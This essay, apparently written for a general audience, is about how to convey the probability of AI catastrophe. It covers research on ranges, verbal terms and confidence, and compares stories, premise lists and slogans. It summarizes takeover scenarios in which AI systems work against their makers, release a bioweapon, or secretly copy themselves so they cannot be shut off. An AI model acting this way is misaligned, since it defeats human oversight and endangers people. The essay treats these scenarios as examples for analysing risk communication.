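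Their second study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, is closer to AI risk because it included forecasts. Half the participants read estimates of how many people would die of COVID-19 each day in the coming week, and the other half read estimates for the past week. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in either case, while the vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.25 standard deviations.

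AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments concludes that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty, which is a fair reading for official statistics. But these studies didn't test a range as wide as Carlsmith's, whose top was about 400 times its bottom. For the COVID-19 hospital range, the ratio was about three. A range as wide as Carlsmith's might make people doubt that the forecaster knows anything.

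Readers may also overlook how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, it hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. A reader without much background might therefore treat "5%, range 0.1% to 40%" much like "5%, range 4% to 6%", so it helps to say explicitly that the range is very wide.

Small average effects can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that how communicating uncertainty affects trust depends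 on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. The 2020 experiments had found no such difference when the subject was immigration. If Dries and colleagues' result applies to AI, skeptics and worried readers may react differently to the same range.

### Words such as "unlikely"

Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" avoid false precision, but Van der Bles and colleagues cite a large body of research showing that people differ considerably in what they take these words to mean.

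The vagueness of "unlikely" is an especially serious problem for AI catastrophe, because the word fits most of the estimates that people argue about. The median skeptic in the 2023 collaboration ended at 0.12%, Carlsmith's first estimate was 5%, and the median concerned participant ended at 20%. All three could truthfully call a catastrophe by their deadline either unlikely or possible. The choice of word probably affects readers, since "unlikely" prompts them to think of reasons a catastrophe won't happen and "possible" prompts them to think of ways it could.

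Adding a word like "estimated" to a number does little to convey uncertainty. In the 2020 experiments, some people read that unemployment had fallen by "116,000" and others that it had fallen by "an estimated 116,000". Both groups thought the figure was equally certain. A writer who wants to describe a probability in words can put the number next to them, as in "unlikely (about 5%)".

### Experts who admit doubt

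How confident a speaker sounds can also affect how seriously people take a forecast. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, reported three experiments in which experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, and non-experts when they expressed certainty. They suggested that people pay more attention to a speaker who surprises them. If this were reliable, a well-known AI researcher could be more persuasive by admitting doubt.

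A larger replication didn't support it. *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Expressing certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations. For non-experts the effect was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Across experts and non-experts together, certainty increased persuasion by 0.18.

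The best available evidence suggests that speakers lose a little influence when they admit doubt. That gives an advantage to people who say that catastrophe is certain and to people who say the whole idea is nonsense. This may not hold for AI, because choosing a restaurant is very different from judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and people may want more caution from someone who predicts the end of civilization.

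### Which forms overstate the risk and which understate it

None of these experiments asked people about AI catastrophe, so any conclusion about how readers would misread an estimate of its risk is partly a guess. Plausibility is probably the easiest measure to mistake for a sign that catastrophe is likely. Ben's 99.7% means only that he has hardly any evidence against a catastrophe, but it could easily appear in a headline as near-certain doom. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, though the figures would be just as large for any other disaster that people know equally little about.

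Quoting only the top of a range, as in "up to 40%", can have the same effect. Carlsmith got 40% by using a high-end guess for every premise. If each of the six high-end guesses had a one-in-ten chance of being justified, independently of the others, the chance that all six were justified would be one in a million. The 0.1% at the bottom is also extreme because it uses a low-end guess for every premise, and quoting it alone makes the risk sound too small.

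Belief also understates the risk if people read it as a probability, since it gives no weight to anything unknown. The word "unlikely" understates it too when the writer means 20% and the reader assumes 1%. Bates's statement that we probably live in a low-risk world can have the same effect. It can be true of his simulations even when the overall probability of catastrophe is nearly 10%, because a few very dangerous worlds account for most of that total.

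In the 2023 collaboration, a few high estimates pulled the skeptics' mean far above their median. Readers who saw only the mean would overestimate how worried the typical skeptic was, but they would miss the few who were more worried if they saw only the median.

A single rounded number makes the forecaster seem to know more than they do, though it doesn't lean toward alarm or reassurance. Adding a range mostly fixes this and reduces readers' trust only slightly. For Carlsmith's 2021 argument, a writer could say that the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises hold is about 5%, that Carlsmith's best guess varied between 1% and 10%, and that the estimate rests mainly on argument, since nobody has yet seen the kind of AI system it concerns.

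## Choosing between a story, a list of premises and a short claim

An author who has settled on a probability of AI catastrophe still has to decide how to present the argument, usually as a story about the future, a list of premises or a short claim such as a book title. All three can describe the same risk but leave readers with very different ideas of how likely it is.

### Stories

The best-known story is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass human abilities by the end of that year. A committee has to decide whether to keep using a system that seems to be working against the company that made it. In one ending, the committee votes to continue, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the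 other, the company slows down for a few months and humans stay in control.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains why they wrote a story. People often said there could be "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like, and a concrete story gives critics something specific to disagree with. Writing it also exposed a problem that a list of premises might never have revealed. The authors tried to write a happy ending in which humanity had more than a few months to solve alignment, but couldn't find international politics that made it believable.

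The disadvantage of a story is that most of its details are unlikely. Lifland says the authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in specifics that they didn't expect to come true. For example, they gave the AI systems one particular set of goals, which Lifland recalls thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The ending shows the deaths without telling readers that many of the authors put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at only about 50%. Lifland now puts it lower.

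A story that follows the most likely course at every point can be too calm. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Such a story would never include a very strange event, even though the chance of at least one over five years is 84%. But if the writer adds a particular strange event, critics can fairly say that it probably won't happen.

#### The year in the title

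Lifland thinks the name "AI 2027" helped make people focus on the date more than the authors had expected. They had chosen the year they considered most likely, which can differ from the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, with only a 20% chance of being right, and the median would be the end of 2029.

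The AI 2027 team did say that the story moves faster than most of them expected, though not always prominently. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing the story would have been annoying. According to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review, almost nobody associated with the project expected events to move as fast as they do in the story.

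On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called the story one of many possible futures and said it would be wrong in many ways. But The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) included a photo caption in which he predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". A reader who saw only the title and caption would reasonably have thought he was confident.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several news articles had wrongly implied the team was confident about 2027. Some had also compared the team's old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how much its views had changed. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The team conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and it had already added a note about them to the introduction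 of *AI 2027*.

AI 2027 reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Lifland told AXRP that the response was mostly positive, even from some people who disagreed with the forecast but thought it worth reading. Critics found problems in the accompanying timelines model. Lifland accepted several points from the commenter titotal and changed the model, but rejected the view that this kind of exercise has little value. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, since starting that kind of discussion was one of the project's aims.

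#### The takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a fictional takeover too. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes many rare cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the story to show that something much smarter than people would have many ways to defeat humanity, and they stress that it isn't a prediction. The reviewer recommends the book to anyone who doubts that an AI would have so many ways to win.

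A story can answer the objection that nobody could lose control of an AI, because one believable example is enough. But it can depend on an assumption that the author hasn't defended. Collier points out in the review *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book's fictional takeover relies heavily on AI jumping quickly from below human ability to far above it. The book's introduction covers this idea in two sentences. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his argument doesn't need a fast jump. If he is right, a second story with slow progress and the same ending would have been good evidence for his view.

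### How could it happen, and how likely is it?

Climate scientists sometimes use stories in a way that separates whether events are plausible from how probable they are. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, describe a storyline as a physically consistent account of past events or of a plausible future. They ask what would drive the events and whether those causes are plausible, without assigning the storyline a probability in advance. For example, city planners might ask what a past storm would do if it struck again with higher seas and warmer air. They could learn that a hospital's generators would flood, which is useful to know even if nobody can say how often such a storm will come.

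An AI company could use a takeover story in the same way, to find out who would have the authority to shut a system down and whether they could do it in time. The method is less suitable for convincing the public that a takeover is likely, because a detailed story can make readers overestimate the probability even if it doesn't state one.

Climate science also shows how people can mistake an extreme scenario for a forecast. Modelers designed the RCP8.5 scenario to represent very high emissions in a world without climate policy. Many later studies and news reports treated it as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) objected in *Nature* that the scenario required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100, and that the policies then in place pointed to roughly 3°C of warming, not 5°C.

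Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *PNAS*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had closely matched the scenario, and argued that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. Both sides could be right, because a scenario can fit the first 15 years and still be far too high for the rest of the century. RCP8.5 can also be a good test of flood defenses even if no one should expect it to happen.

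A similar caution applies to *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. That supports the story, but it is much weaker evidence for the takeover in 2030. The AI Futures Project wrote in the story that its forecast was much better grounded up to 2026 than afterwards.

The AI Futures Project labeled its next story, *AI 2040*, more clearly. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, and the team introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The label means readers shouldn't judge the story by whether it comes true, though they still have to ask whether the plan could work. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that it would persuade politicians, because much of it would seem too strange to them.

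### A list of premises

A list lets readers find the step they doubt. It can also expose steps that an author left out. The Argument's reviewer had to reconstruct part of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and found three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length:

1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
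3. All existing plans to prevent this will fail.

The reviewer also found two that they rely on but barely defend:

4. Nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI that lacks long-term goals of its own.
5. Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

The reviewer largely accepts the first premise and thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about the fourth. Many people disagree because they expect companies to build a much better chatbot that answers questions and has no ambitions, not because they think they could outwit a hostile superintelligence. Someone who read only the takeover story might miss this alternative, because the AI in the story already has goals.

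Readers of a list of premises, such as Carlsmith's, can lose track of the conditions or forget the other routes to catastrophe, so the list needs conditional wording ("if companies build such systems, then...") and a reminder of those routes. A bare premise such as "people fail to regain control" also doesn't help readers who can't picture how that would happen.

### A short claim

A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is easy to remember and makes the authors' view clear, but readers can easily miss the "if". The title doesn't give the probability that anyone will build a superintelligence. The reviewer for *The Argument* accepts the claim for the kind of AI the book describes, but bets that nobody will succeed in building one. Someone who was certain that the title was true, but thought superintelligence had a 30% chance of ever being built, would put the risk of extinction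 from it at 30%.

The title also omits the book's qualification about current methods. A reader who expects much better methods by the time superintelligence is possible could accept the argument and reject the title.

#### Saying what you believe

The best defense of the title is that it is honest. Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, so a milder title would have misrepresented their view. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky also thinks moderation can be self-defeating, because a warning that AI might end life on Earth is hard to take seriously if it only asks companies to accept voluntary audits.

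Yudkowsky's position resembles that of someone who thinks a plane has a 50% chance of crashing and wants to ground it before the engineers investigate. A 50% chance of a crash, or even a 5% chance, is reason enough to ground the plane. This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't support claiming certainty.

Yudkowsky and Soares do admit in the book that they don't know when the danger will arrive. A review in the newsletter Transformer quotes their comparison of AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are "not sure at all" whether the next rung is the fatal one. They are certain about what will happen when the danger arrives, and the title conveys only that certainty.

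#### Does near-certainty cost trust?

Several reviewers who share the worry about AI thought the book claimed more than it had shown. Collier argues that both the certainty of doom and the failure of every attempt to prevent it depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Transformer's reviewer found too many unjustified assumptions and disliked the smug tone, which seemed especially unwise in a book calling for such drastic policies. The Argument's reviewer agreed with about half of the book but found it maddening.

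These reactions suggest that overstating a case can lose the trust of people who know the subject. They are much weaker evidence about other readers. Collier didn't try to guess whether newcomers would find the book convincing, and The Argument's reviewer didn't know whether extreme claims win or lose public support. In Løhre and colleagues' replication, which used restaurant recommendations, experts who expressed certainty were slightly more persuasive. A title could therefore attract the general public while repelling careful skeptics.

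The title's effect is also hard to separate from that of the argument behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares might have lost less trust if they had kept the title but better defended the premises they left out. A title such as *Superintelligence Might Kill Us* would not have addressed Collier's objection about sudden jumps.

### What experiments on form have found

The choice of form would matter less if writers could correct a story's bias by adding a probability. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) is a study of how people use narratives and stated probabilities together. Slides from the research institute Decision Research describe an experiment in which 58 people, nearly all graduate students, read simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack. The forecasts combined a narrative with a stated probability of 1%,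 5% or 10%.

People who were less good with numbers relied more on the narrative and less on the stated probability than those who were good with them. Their sense of how likely the attack was hardly changed with the probability. The group was small and highly educated, so the result may not hold exactly for the public. But if some graduate students pay little attention to the difference between 1% and 10%, an author can't assume that "about 5%" at the end of a frightening story will correct every reader's impression.

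Other studies compare stories with statistics. *The narrative bias revisited* explains that people are biased when they don't weigh samples according to their size, such as when they give a few personal accounts as much weight as a large survey. It also warns that the findings are hard to combine because researchers have measured the effect in different ways, including probability judgments, perceived risk and actual decisions.

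#### Answering objections and spelling out support

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined many experiments on whether good habits of argument make a message less persuasive. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes the results.

| What the message does | Number of studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| States its overall conclusion | 17 | 0.10 |
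| Makes that conclusion more specific | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names its sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out its supporting arguments | 18 | 0.14 |
| Raises objections and answers them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raises objections without answering them | 65 | −0.05 |

The effects are small. If half of all readers are persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54% of those who saw the objections answered were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who didn't. The first five habits helped a little on average, although an author might fear that spelling everything out would give critics more to attack.

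The last row is the exception, because authors who mention an objection they can't answer tend to lose a little persuasiveness. Anyone who writes honestly about AI risk will sometimes have to mention one, because nobody knows how well current safety methods will work on much more capable systems.

In many of the studies O'Keefe reviews, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people had a reason to think hard about the message. A book with unexplained premises may therefore do worst with careful skeptics, who are most likely to look for them.

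#### No form reliably wins

A larger review suggests that writers shouldn't expect much from any choice of form. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, drew on 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to use a narrative. The typical difference was again a correlation of about 0.10. The range they calculated for the probable result of a new, similar study usually included both positive and negative values, so the form that works better on average can easily work worse the next time.

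O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that a small difference in persuasiveness between two messages doesn't mean that either is ineffective, since both might persuade well. Most research of this kind concerns everyday choices, such as exercising or buying a product, and measures whether people agree with the message, not whether they come away with an accurate probability. A story and a list could persuade the same number of people that AI is dangerous and still leave them with very different ideas of how dangerous it is.

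### The same risk written three ways

Suppose an author thinks there is about an 8% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2060. The author could present this as a story:

> In 2041, a shipping company lets an AI system run its ports. Costs fall, and its rivals do the same. Within six years, similar systems run power stations, banks and most food deliveries. Engineers discover that some of the systems have been secretly copying themselves to other computers. Switching them off would empty the shops within days, so the government waits. By the time it acts, it can't switch them off at all.
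>
> *Correction: These exact events are very unlikely, but there are about 8 chances in 100 that people permanently lose control to AI by 2060 in some way, and 92 in 100 that they don't.*

The correction separates the probability of the story from the probability of the outcome. It uses counts because Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer errors when they counted cases than when they estimated percentages. Nobody seems to have tested whether counts would help with a story about AI.

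The same author could write a list of premises:

> 1. By 2060, companies can build AI systems that run large organizations without human help (80%).
> 2. They put such systems in charge of essential services (50%).
> 3. Some of those systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend (30%).
> 4. People never regain control (40%).
>
> *Correction: Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and routes that skip at least one step add about 3 percentage points to the total.*

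The four percentages multiply to 4.8%, but the correction brings the total to about 8%, as in the story. Without it, a reader might think the author put the whole risk at about 5%, or might lower the last two percentages because they are hard to believe in today's world.

The short version might be:

> If we put AI in charge of essential services, we could lose control of our future forever.
>
> *Correction: We probably wouldn't, because testing might catch faulty systems before we depended on them, and people might keep the ability to run essential services themselves.*

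According to the list, once AI systems are in charge of essential services, there is a 12% chance (0.30 × 0.40) that they have unintended goals and people never regain control. Writing "we *will* lose control" would be catchier, but false by the author's own estimate. "Could" is true but vague, so readers can tell from the reasons for doubt which way the author leans.

The corrections make each version longer and less dramatic. They affect the short claim most, because its correction is longer than the claim itself. That correction won't fit on a book cover, but it would fit on the first page, and a news article that quoted the title could include it.

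### Should authors choose the form that persuades?

If most people greatly underestimate the risk from AI, a frightening story might bring their estimates closer to the truth, even if it persuades them by being vivid. If the danger is extinction, an author might feel obliged to use whatever works. Lifland was open about wanting the attention, telling AXRP that a story can feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it.

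But anyone can use this reasoning. An author who greatly overestimates the risk would be just as sure that readers needed to be frightened. Someone who thinks AI is safe could write an equally moving story about a child who dies because regulators delayed a cure. Readers can't judge which author is right by how moved they are, but they can check a stated probability and the reasons behind it.

People who are worried for the wrong reasons may also support the wrong policies. Collier makes this argument against recommending Yudkowsky and Soares's book just because it raises awareness. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This restriction makes more sense if a single AI could suddenly become unstoppable than if several become dangerous over years and people have chances to catch them. Readers persuaded of the danger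 by a story about a sudden takeover may not realize that they have also accepted an assumption about which policy is needed.

Authors probably lose less influence by informing people than many of them fear. If O'Keefe and Hoeken are right, an author who gives up the more persuasive form usually loses little influence, and may lose none. Stating the conclusion, spelling out the support and answering objections all tend to help persuade readers. An author who admits an objection they can't answer may lose a few readers, but hiding it would keep those readers by withholding a reason they might have found important.

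None of this requires an author to sound moderate. Yudkowsky and Soares state their view when they write that everyone would die. An author who put the risk at 10% and borrowed their title to get attention would mislead readers, as would one who privately expected extinction but wrote only that AI "raises important safety questions". People can also recommend a work while saying that they partly disagree with it. Collier notes that Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers while saying they were much less certain of its main premise.
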